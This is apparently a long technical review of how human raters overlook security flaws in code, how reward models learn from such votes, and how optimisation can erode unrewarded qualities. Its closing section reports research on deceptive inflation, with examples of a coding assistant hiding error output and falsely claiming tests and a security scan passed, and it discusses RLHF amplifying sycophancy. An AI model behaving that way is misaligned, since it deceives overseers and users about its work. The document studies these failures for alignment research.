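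In the other task, the developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. None of them made the program check that the server's certificate matched the name of the server it was connecting to. The program still connects without this check, so nothing looks wrong until an attacker impersonates the server.

After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. They said no in only 11 of 88 cases, 8 without Copilot and 3 with it. The developers were therefore overconfident with or without an assistant. Copilot greatly improved the qualities they could see but left security about the same, and few of them noticed that anything was missing.

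### When nobody mentions security

The participants in these studies knew that security mattered. Raters who are asked only to pick the better answer, like programmers at work, may not be reminded of it.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, observed 14 professional developers as they worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The tasks involved security risks but did not mention them. In one, for example, the developer had to build the part of a website that updates a user's profile. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although an interviewer had just asked them about it. (One passage of the paper puts the number at 12.)

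Only two of the 14 developers caught a flaw that the task had not pointed out, and only one of them did so unaided. That developer noticed that the generated code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's user number. The second developer asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer mentioned attacks that overload a server, which the developer admitted not having thought of. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or expressed satisfaction with code that still had vulnerabilities. Whether developers had started their careers before or after AI assistants spread did not predict who did well.

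Fourteen people are too few for reliable percentages, and less is at stake in a research session than at work. One developer was satisfied with the code in the study but said he would not have been satisfied with it at work. Even so, the interview should have made the participants more alert to security than usual, so it is more striking that they didn't mention it.

Language models also judge code less accurately when they aren't told what to look for. Liu and colleagues trained two models to compare code, then removed the instruction that named security as the criterion. Accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other. People may not respond the same way, but if they do, the 59.7% that developers scored when judging security overestimates how well raters would do when asked only which program they prefer.

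Many users have less training than any of these participants. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, or describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. About 45% of the professional developers said they always checked the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked had no programming background. Professionals, novices and non-programmers held similar views of the code's quality, so they differed mainly in how well they could examine it. These are self-reports, so actual checking may be rarer.

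### What wins votes

When raters cannot see a difference in security, they choose between programs on some other basis. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies such choices on a public website of the same name. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both. The visitor can try the programs side by side before voting. The site shows neither program until both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, and the paper ranks the models using votes from 4,731 of them.

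More than a third of the requests were for web pages, and another 16% were for games. One visitor asked for a program to plan online events, then tested the form with a date, a time and a placeholder name. It worked, so the visitor next complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours. Zhuo and colleagues present this as a natural progression from testing functions to judging the experience of using them, but neither step would expose a missing security check.

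In 72% of the recorded sessions, visitors interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less, and in only 5.5% for more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough to find out whether a button works. These figures leave out any time spent reading the code. Visitors could also give separate verdicts on aspects such as correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design, but Zhuo and colleagues do not list security among them.

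The votes seem to depend on what the programs did on screen. Zhuo and colleagues had 15 language models predict the votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with the output or screenshots added. Thirteen predicted better with the extra information. GPT-4o's score rose from 54.6% to 63.8% when the options were a win for either side or a tie. This evidence is indirect because it comes from models' predictions of what people liked, but it fits the site's purpose of letting people judge behaviour they could not easily work out from the code.

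Two experienced programmers later judged 470 of the comparisons, with up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, so visitors seem to have been reasonably good judges of what they could see. The agreement provides little evidence about hidden qualities, because the experts, like the visitors, judged the programs by trying them out.

Raters probably prefer code with comments too, though the evidence is less direct. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes a study by Börstler and Paech which suggested that comments make code seem more readable to programmers, whether or not the comments are good. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier work in which comments were crucial to how people chose between code samples on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.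 Comments can also mislead models. Liu and colleagues trained two models to judge programs without comments. When they put the comments back, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. They suspect that pleasant comments make faulty code look right.

The effect of length and formatting is harder to predict for code than for prose. A longer program may look more thorough, but many programmers value brevity, and Cursor rewards its model for being brief. Programmers' tastes also differ. Liu and colleagues asked their developers which of two programs they would use for each of 309 tasks, and only 145 pairs produced a preference without conflict among the three judges.

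### Overlooking a flaw and preferring it

These studies are good evidence that raters miss security problems. Developers rated about three-quarters of the security pairs as ties even when asked to compare security, professionals rarely recognised that their own code was insecure, and almost nobody in the observation study found a flaw without help. The studies' settings differ enough that no single weakness in method explains all three results.

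Much less evidence supports the claim that raters reward something that harms security. In CodePrefBench, the majority chose the vulnerable program in only 7 of 207 pairs. When the developers saw a difference between the programs, they preferred the secure one by nearly seven to one, so their votes as a whole weakly favoured security.

Raters could still favour vulnerable code without meaning to. Suppose they had to choose which program they would use, with no ties allowed, and that they voted as before in the 54 pairs where they saw a difference in security and went by appearance in the other 153. The vulnerable programs already have 7 votes, and a majority of the 207 is 104, so raters would choose vulnerable code more often than secure code only if it looked better in at least 97 of the 153 pairs where they missed the flaw, or about 63%. If they noticed no flaws at all, it would only have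 to look better in more than half of all the pairs.

None of these studies measured how often vulnerable code looks better than secure code. It may look better when security has a visible drawback, such as an extra check. But the secure login function is at least as short as the vulnerable one and arguably tidier, so raters who care only about appearance might choose it. A direct test would show raters secure and vulnerable versions of the same program, each with and without comments and in longer and shorter forms, and ask which they would use. The answer would probably vary with the type of vulnerability.

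## How a reward model reads a difference the rater missed

If raters split evenly between the secure login function and the vulnerable one, their votes do not show whether they thought the flaw was trivial or never saw it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) changes the Bradley–Terry formula to work out the consequences.

Suppose raters pick answer B over answer A with probability p. The log-odds of that choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero for an even split and positive when raters favour B. In the Bradley–Terry formula they equal the gap between the two scores, r(B) − r(A). Xing's version has two parts:

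log-odds of choosing B = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better B is than A according to a judge who has considered everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much attention the rater pays to that difference. At β = 1 the difference counts in full, and at β = 0 it has no effect on the vote. The term η is the effect of defaults, such as a habit of picking the first answer or a preference for a familiar format.

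The formula resembles one that economists derive for people who decide how much information to gather when gathering it takes effort. Xing assumes the formula describes raters and does not claim to derive it for them.

### Close differences and hidden ones

A comparison can be hard because the two answers are close in value, as when two functions differ only in their variable names. It can also be hard because the rater can't see an important difference. The two login functions differ greatly in value, but most raters cannot see why.

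Suppose B gets 52.5% of the votes in each of two cases, a log-odds of 0.1, and raters have no defaults. In the first case, the raters may have paid full attention (β = 1) to a true difference of Δ = 0.1. In the second, the true difference may be 2 and the attention 0.05. Bradley–Terry fitting gives B the same lead of 0.1 both times, because the votes depend only on the product βΔ.

Low attention also makes votes less informative. When βΔ is small, it moves the vote share away from 50% by about βΔ/4. The random error in a vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many. Xing proves that finding out which of two answers is better, with an error rate of at most α, takes at least

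n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

votes, where δ is the size of the true difference. For a difference of 1.5 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 2 votes at full attention, 144 at β = 0.1 and 576 at β = 0.05. At β = 0, no number is enough. The bound assumes that raters have no defaults and that the developer knows β, so real data would be harder to use.

A common way to save on labelling is to collect extra votes on the pairs where the reward model is least certain. This makes sense if the responses in those pairs are close in quality. If they differ in a way raters can't see, the extra votes are nearly random, and better pair selection does not make raters inspect the code more closely.

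### A worked example

Suppose a program's true value is v + 2s, where v is its visible quality and s is 1 if the program is secure and 0 otherwise. Program A has v = 1 and s = 0, so its value is 1. Program B has an extra check that makes it longer and less tidy, which lowers v to 0.5, but it has s = 1, so its value is 2.5.

A judge who sees everything responds to the full difference of 1.5 and picks B with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. A rater who misses security compares 0.5 with 1 and picks B with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. If raters notice security in 5% of cases, B's share of the votes is

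0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.38 ≈ 0.40

The reward model therefore ranks A higher. The table shows how the result changes with the share of cases in which raters notice security.

| Security noticed | Raters pick B | B's lead in the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 38% | −0.50 |
| 5% of cases | 40% | −0.41 |
| 20% | 47% | −0.14 |
| 28% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Always | 82% | 1.50 |

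The reward model ranks the responses correctly only once raters notice security in about 28% of cases. Even at 50%, the lead it gives the better response is about a quarter of the true lead.

How often raters must notice security for B, the secure program, to score higher depends on how much worse it looks than A. If B's visible quality were 0.1 below A's, raters would need to notice security in about 6% of cases, and if it were a full point below, in 50%. If the two programs looked equally good, B would score higher if raters noticed security in any cases at all. The developers in CodePrefBench saw a difference in 26% of the security pairs, but they had been told to look for one, and the numbers in this example are invented, so the comparison does not show whether real raters notice security often enough.

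In Xing's terms, the 40% vote is consistent with a true difference of 1.5, attention of about 0.06 and a default of −0.5 from B's appearance. It is equally consistent with attentive raters who have no defaults and a program B that is actually worse by 0.41. Xing proves that for any set of true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Training a larger reward model on the same votes cannot show which explanation is right.

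### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

In the example, most raters picked the wrong program. Xing constructs a case with three answers in which most raters pick the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted ranking is still wrong. The answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters have no defaults, but they pay more attention to some pairs than to others.

| Pair | True lead | Attention | Votes for the better answer | Votes the fitted scores predict |
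|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 63% |
| B over C | 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 65% |

If each answer has a single score, A's lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. In the votes, those two leads add up to 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, but A's lead over C in direct comparison is only 0.2, so no set of scores can match all three. The best-fitting scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because B's advantage over C was easy to see.

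This could happen with code if B and C were nearly identical programs with one obvious difference, while A was built so differently that comparing it with either took a lot of work. If raters paid equal attention to every pair, the order would not reverse, because every lead would shrink by the same factor.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The data, excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Inconsistencies that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where random voting error was the only cause of inconsistency (p = 0.008).

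This is fairly good evidence that one score per model does not quite fit the votes, but weak evidence about attention. The misfit was small, and when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the result weakened to p = 0.06. Visitors with different tastes, or different kinds of questions, could also have produced the misfit.

The test would also miss the problem in the worked example. If raters consistently favour the tidier program, their votes can fit a single set of scores perfectly, even though those scores partly measure tidiness. A developer who finds no inconsistencies in the data has therefore not ruled out that raters missed a difference in quality.

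### What the rater believed

A developer who knew what a rater had overlooked could interpret the vote differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically, assuming that a rater values an answer by a weighted sum of the features the rater believes it has. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that beliefs about how capable the system is can also change preferences.

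One of their examples concerns code with four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater sees four programs and notices no vulnerabilities, although the fourth contains one. Suppose the rater scores programs with weights of −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Program | Vulnerability, as believed | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rater's score |
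|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A developer who knows this table but not the weights can work out three of the weights from the scores. The weight on vulnerabilities is always multiplied by zero, so any value fits the scores, including +10, which would favour vulnerable code. Lang and Forré call the remaining set of possible errors the "ambiguity".

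An ordinary reward model does not have this table. It is trained on the actual fourth program, including the vulnerability, with a score of 3. The simplest fit gives vulnerabilities a weight of zero. This is less alarming than a positive weight, but it treats vulnerabilities as if the raters had judged them irrelevant, when the raters never judged them at all.

A fifth program can resolve the ambiguity if it has the same true features as the fourth, but the rater notices the vulnerability and gives a score of −2. Validity contributes 3, so the vulnerability must contribute −5. The developer can then correct the fourth program's score from 3 to −2, even though the rater still hasn't noticed its flaw.

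A developer who doesn't know the rater's beliefs sees two programs with identical features but scores of 3 and −2. A least-squares fit gives both the average, 0.5, which makes the penalty for a vulnerability 2.5 instead of 5. If raters noticed one such flaw in 20, the penalty would be 0.25. If the developer knew the raters' beliefs, the fit would recover the full penalty of 5.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that raters believed they saw can produce every combination that can occur in a program. Raters must therefore notice each kind of flaw sometimes, though they can miss it most of the time. But if they always spot injection flaws and weak password hashes together, their scores determine the total penalty for the two flaws but not how to divide it between them. Prior knowledge about the weights can resolve such cases, for example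 if the developer already knows that the two flaws are equally serious.

The method requires the developer to know what each program contains and what the rater believed it contained. Lang and Forré suggest getting both from the internal representations of large AI models. The developer might imitate a rater's beliefs by prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it.

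For security, the method may also solve only the easier half of the problem. Developers don't need raters to establish that vulnerabilities are bad, and a developer who can already tell which programs are vulnerable has most of what it needs to penalise them directly. Raters' judgements could still help decide how much inconvenience a given protection is worth.

### Collecting more labels

Adding raters averages out random mistakes, but not a shared tendency to choose the wrong answer. In the worked example, each vote has only a 40% chance of going to B. More votes give a more precise estimate of the raters' preference for A, so the majority becomes less reliable as raters are added. The chance that most raters pick B is 40% with one rater, 27% with nine, about 2% with 101, and less than one in a billion with 1,001.

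Checking whether raters agree does not solve this either. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study models that learn from several imperfect supervisors. They point out that if the truth changes by some amount and every supervisor's error changes by the opposite amount, all the labels stay the same. Disagreements therefore reveal how supervisors' errors differ but not the error they share. In one of their examples, two situations produce identical data, but the best weighting of the two supervisors is reversed between them. Telling the situations apart requires clean labels, though not necessarily many. Their proofs cover simple linear models, but the argument about a shared error does not depend on that.

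*JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for preference labels, describes a practical version of the problem in which an annotator prefers a longer but wrong answer, and several judges who also favor length approve the label. A system that treats the judges as independent assigns higher confidence to the label with each approval. *JABER* instead allows for the possibility that the judges share a bias and adds a more informative check.

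Individual raters may have some of the missing information. If each of 100 raters has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99%. The vote doesn't record what that rater noticed, but a written comment such as "the name field allows SQL injection" would, and someone could check it. This works only for flaws that raters sometimes notice.

General explanations of a choice are less trustworthy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped the answers, so that participants were shown the one they had rejected as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected.

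Response times might also help distinguish close calls from easy ones. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their speed gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Response times would probably not expose a flaw that nobody suspects, because a rater who sees nothing wrong has no reason to hesitate.

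Another approach is to estimate raters' defaults and remove them. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a separate bias term for each annotator, a practical counterpart of η, when training a model directly on preferences. In the worked example, a developer who somehow knew that B's appearance contributed −0.5 could subtract it from the fitted lead of −0.41, leaving 0.09. That would suggest that B has some other advantage, but not how large. By Xing's bound, confirming even its direction would take nearly 400 votes on this one pair. If raters never noticed security, nothing would be left after the subtraction.

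### Random errors and shared ones

Reward models tolerate random errors surprisingly well. Wu trained two small ones on a public set of chatbot comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Halving the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers required randomly reversing 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other.

Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when the reversed pairs were those with the smallest score gaps, but left it mostly intact when they were those with the largest. Pairs with a hidden difference would tend to have small gaps, so errors about security may fall where they do the most damage. This is an inference, since Wu's data were not about code and raters who miss a flaw do not systematically vote against the secure answer.

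A reward model can also become biased when its labels carry no information. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, which removes all information about preference, the model's scores correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels). If votes on security are close to random, the reward model may likewise score answers by some visible feature that nobody chose to reward.

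A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often outperforms the weaker one, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. But Li and Cai explain that the student filters out the errors it cannot represent and inherits those it can. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error lead to a student error of 3 or 6, depending on which kind of mistake they make. A capable reward model would probably learn a preference for shorter code because the pattern is easy, whereas scattered slips by tired raters follow no pattern it could easily learn.

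Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely on misleading cues, such as recognising cows by the pasture behind them. They found that a student trained on the teacher's labels improves on the teacher if it gets enough labels and if unusual cases, such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the teacher's training data and the student's. When the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped in their experiments. For code, tidiness could be such a cue if tidy programs are usually secure in the data that shaped the raters' judgement but less often in the programs they compare.

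### Labels from people who saw the flaw

If the labels are what limits reward models, models of similar size should judge security much better when they learn from people who noticed the flaws. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested dozens of reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs, including 991 in which one program was more secure. Choosing at random would score 50%.

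| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B, specialised in code | 73.7% | 49.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 93.3% |

Themis-RM-8B is Paul and colleagues' own model. Like the Skywork model, it is built on Qwen3, an open family of language models, and has about 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain its lead on security. They trained it on more than 350,000 code preferences, many taken from programmers' changes to real projects. When a programmer fixes a vulnerability, the old and new versions form a pair, and the label comes from somebody who knew about the flaw.

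Telling the model which quality to judge probably accounts for little of the improvement. A version trained without such instructions averaged 87.9% across the five qualities in the test, compared with 89.8% for the full model.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the training methods also differed in other ways. More than three-quarters of the security pairs in the test were fixes taken from real projects, so Themis-RM may have benefited from training on similar material from other projects. The Skywork model's 75% shows that a general-purpose reward model can often identify the more secure code, perhaps because its underlying language model had already learned about security or because repaired code tends to look better in other ways.

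Fixes also cover only the flaws that somebody eventually found. They provide labels for some flaws that raters miss, but a vulnerability that every programmer on a project overlooks never becomes a training pair.

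## What optimisation does to a property the reward leaves out

Training a coding model on a score that ignores security can make its programs more secure, make them less secure or leave their security unchanged. The result depends largely on how score and security were related in the programs the model wrote before this training. If higher-scoring programs tended to be more secure, training on the score makes the code more secure, and if they tended to be less secure, it has the opposite effect.

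### From scores to a trained model

For a given request, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The usual objective is to find the π that maximises

(average of r under π) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average under π of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)). It is zero if training has not changed the model and grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A small λ penalises drift heavily, while a large one lets the model drift further to reach higher scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes practical RLHF as a compromise in which the model moves far enough to improve its behaviour but not so far that it reaches answers the reward model scores unreliably.

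At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. This requires r(y) − (1/λ) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(λ × the gap in their scores).

In the worked example on reward models, raters noticed security in 5% of cases, and the vulnerable program A ended up with a lead of 0.41 over program B. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often.

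| λ | Share of answers that are the vulnerable program A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 98% |

At λ = 1, the model writes A as often as raters chose it. With stronger optimisation, it writes A almost every time, even if raters preferred A only 60–40.

### The covariance rule

Real models can give many different answers to a request. Let s(y) be the hidden quality of answer y, here its security. By the formula above, a small increase in λ changes the probability of each answer at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the current average score. Multiplying by s(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in average security:

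d(average s) / dλ = average of s(y) · (r(y) − r̄) = Cov(s, r)

The covariance is positive if higher-scoring answers tend to be more secure, and negative if they tend to be less secure. It can differ from zero even when the reward model does not score security, because the visible features it does score may be correlated with security in the coding model's answers.

If r and s are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ, then training shifts their averages but leaves their spread and correlation unchanged, so average security moves by λρ. In the last column below, a program is assumed to be exploitable if its security falls below a threshold, set so that 20% of the starting model's programs are exploitable.

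| Correlation ρ | Change in score at λ = 2 | Change in security | Exploitable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +2.0 | −0.6 | 40% |
| 0 | +2.0 | 0 | 20% |
| +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.6 | 7% |

The score improves equally in all three cases, so a developer watching only the score could not tell them apart.

The effect of preference training on security depends on how rater approval and security correlate among answers to the same request. A correlation across requests does not help. A model may write code that is both well liked and secure for easy tasks, and neither for hard ones, but training on a request only makes some answers to that request more likely than others.

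### What decides the sign in code

General competence is one source of positive correlation between the reward and a property it leaves out. Code that correctly handles a user called O'Brien probably uses parameters in its database query, which also stop SQL injection. The correlation can be negative when effort goes into visible features at the expense of hidden ones, or when protections get in the user's way. For example, a program that refuses to connect to a server with an invalid certificate looks broken, and switching off the check makes the error disappear.

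The correlation may sometimes be close to zero. In Python, a password-reset code can come from the `random` module, whose output an attacker may be able to predict, or from the `secrets` module, which is designed for this purpose. The two versions are about equally long and their output looks the same.

A simple model shows how competence and effort combine. Let c be an answer's general competence and a the attention it gives to visible features at the expense of hidden ones. If c and a vary independently, with visible quality equal to c + a and hidden quality equal to c − a, then

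Cov(visible, hidden) = Var(c) − Var(a)

The correlation is +0.3 if competence accounts for 65% of the variation in visible quality, and −0.3 if it accounts for 35%. Rewarding visible quality is therefore more likely to improve security in a model whose answers range from broken to excellent than in one whose answers all work and differ mainly in polish. A model could move from the first state to the second during training as broken answers become rare, so the reward model alone is not enough to determine the sign of the correlation.

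The effect also depends on how strongly the starting model already favours one program. At λ = 2, the lead of 0.41 raises the rate of writing the vulnerable program from 50% to 69% in one model, but only from 2% to about 4% in another.

### Strong optimisation and rare answers

Under weak optimisation, whether a property increases or decreases depends on whether answers with more of it score higher or lower on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the exact change depends on the covariance between the property and exp(λr), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of optimisation. As λ grows, exp(λr) gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few of them can reverse the direction of the change.

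Suppose half of a model's programs are secure and all score 0. Of the vulnerable half, nine in ten score −0.5 and one in ten is so polished that it scores 2. The vulnerable programs average −0.25, so weak optimisation makes the model slightly more secure. Once λ passes about 0.6, the polished programs become common enough to make the model less secure than it was at the start, and at λ = 2 about 85% of its programs are vulnerable. In such a case, a small trial run could wrongly suggest that stronger optimisation would improve security.

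Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler rule, which uses averages, on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others.

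This is good evidence that the sign of the score gap predicts the direction of change, at least for this form of selection. Keeping the best of N answers is another way to optimise a reward, and in the normal example the best of about 27 would match λ = 2. But sycophancy may be an easier case than security, because a reader can see whether an answer agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the unwanted property from becoming more common than it was before training. In the two-program example, the correction subtracts 0.41 from the vulnerable program's score. But to apply it, the developer must be able to detect the property during training.

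### Workers who shift effort to the measured task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offer a theory of how a negative correlation arises when an employer can measure only part of a worker's job. For example, a school might pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. The bonus may make teachers work harder, but it also shifts their effort toward the skills that are tested.

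Whether such a bonus is worthwhile depends on the sign of

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and their ratio is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 3 an hour, the result is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the bonus does harm. If the two tasks make each other easier, the ratio is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

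Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest example is a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can move effort freely between the two, and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort to speed, so the best contract is a fixed wage. This result also assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client wishes when he has no preference himself. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, students playing experts earned the same markup whichever service they provided, yet often failed to do the equivalent for their customers.

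Field evidence supports the basic mechanism. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, followed 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that per-item bonuses raised output but lowered quality.

A coding model does not tire, but a cap on computation or a reward for brevity, like the one Cursor uses, can play the role of limited effort. When a program has to be short, a file-size check competes with other lines for space. The secure login function takes no more space than the insecure one, so it involves no such competition. The theory therefore applies to only some vulnerabilities. The nearest thing to a fixed wage is a low λ, which keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour and protects security only if that behaviour was good.

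### Published scores in nursing homes

A change in American health policy let researchers observe the unrewarded qualities directly. In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing selected quality scores for nursing homes, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of care, many of which the published scores did not cover.

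Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' quality improved on the published dimensions and worsened on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they had probably moved effort from the unpublished dimensions to the published ones. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes reacted in the same way as for-profit ones.

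The shift did not necessarily leave residents worse off overall. Lu points out that concentrating on the published dimensions may be a good use of limited resources if those dimensions matter most to residents' health. Studies also disagree about the size of the effect. *Does Information Matter?* (2011) found that the same policy was generally unrelated to quality or to consumer demand, although homes facing more competition improved more. Gains on some dimensions and losses on others could cancel out in a broad measure of quality, which could explain why the two studies differ on quality. It would not explain why they differ on demand, which Lu found did respond to the published scores.

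Care can also be rewarded at some times and not at others. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes reacted strongly to a central inspection, but nearly all of these reactions stopped as soon as it ended.

Nursing-home managers knew which scores the agency published and could plan around them. Training can lower the unscored quality of a coding model's work without any such knowledge or planning, so the study of published scores is a closer parallel for the loss of quality than for the process that leads to it.

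### Objectives that omit something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if optimisation continues without limit. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and a machine maximises an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, and the machine's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, with starting values chosen for easy arithmetic and no attribute allowed below zero.

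| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine's early changes are improvements because the site had too little revenue and engagement. Later changes do harm, even though the score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any remaining amount could be given up for a little more of a rewarded attribute. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the omitted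 attribute cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

Preference training usually breaks two of these assumptions. The penalty for drift stops optimisation long before the highest possible score, and lowering security does not always make room for more of what the reward measures. Replacing `secrets` with `random`, for example, would not raise the reward. The result applies best where a protection has drawbacks that raters can see and the developer optimises heavily. It gives no reason to expect security to fall to its minimum in general.

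Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in score is a real gain. The second is to have people regularly revise the objective, adding whatever has become most valuable at the margin. Both require someone to know what the objective leaves out, and the second also fails if the machine changes things faster than people can react.

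### Looking better and paying to look good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose actions also affect how much the rater sees. In one example, an assistant tries to install two pieces of software, and the second installation fails. The assistant can add `2> /dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. A rater who sees no error may conclude that the assistant never attempted the second installation, which looks better than a failure. If raters seldom suspect that errors have been hidden, training rewards the model for hiding them.

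In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a suspicious rater may think the assistant skipped it. The assistant can print a long log to prove that it ran the installation. Raters dislike reading the log, but if they are suspicious enough, they still prefer it to no message.

Lang and colleagues compare the true value of what a model did with the value the rater would expect after seeing part of it. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the reverse. A model shows deceptive inflation, relative to another model, if its average overestimation error is larger and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is smaller than the other model's but its true value is lower. In that case, the model has corrected the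 rater's low estimate in a way that made the true value worse.

These invented numbers show how the definitions apply to a coding model.

| What the model does | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports this in one line | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs nothing but claims that tests and a security scan passed | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Runs the tests and pastes in the full log | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

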